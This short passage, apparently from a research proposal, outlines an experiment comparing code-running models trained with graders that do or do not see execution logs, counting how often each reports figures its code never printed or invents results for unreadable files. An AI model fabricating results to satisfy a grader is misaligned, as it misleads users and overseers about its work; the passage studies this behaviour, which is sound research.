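Researchers could test the grader's effect directly by training two copies of a model that can run code, one with a grader that reads only the final text and the other with a grader that also receives the execution record. They would keep complete logs for both and count how often each copy reported a number that its code had not printed. Some of the test files should be unreadable, to show whether the copies learn to admit a failure or to make up a figure.
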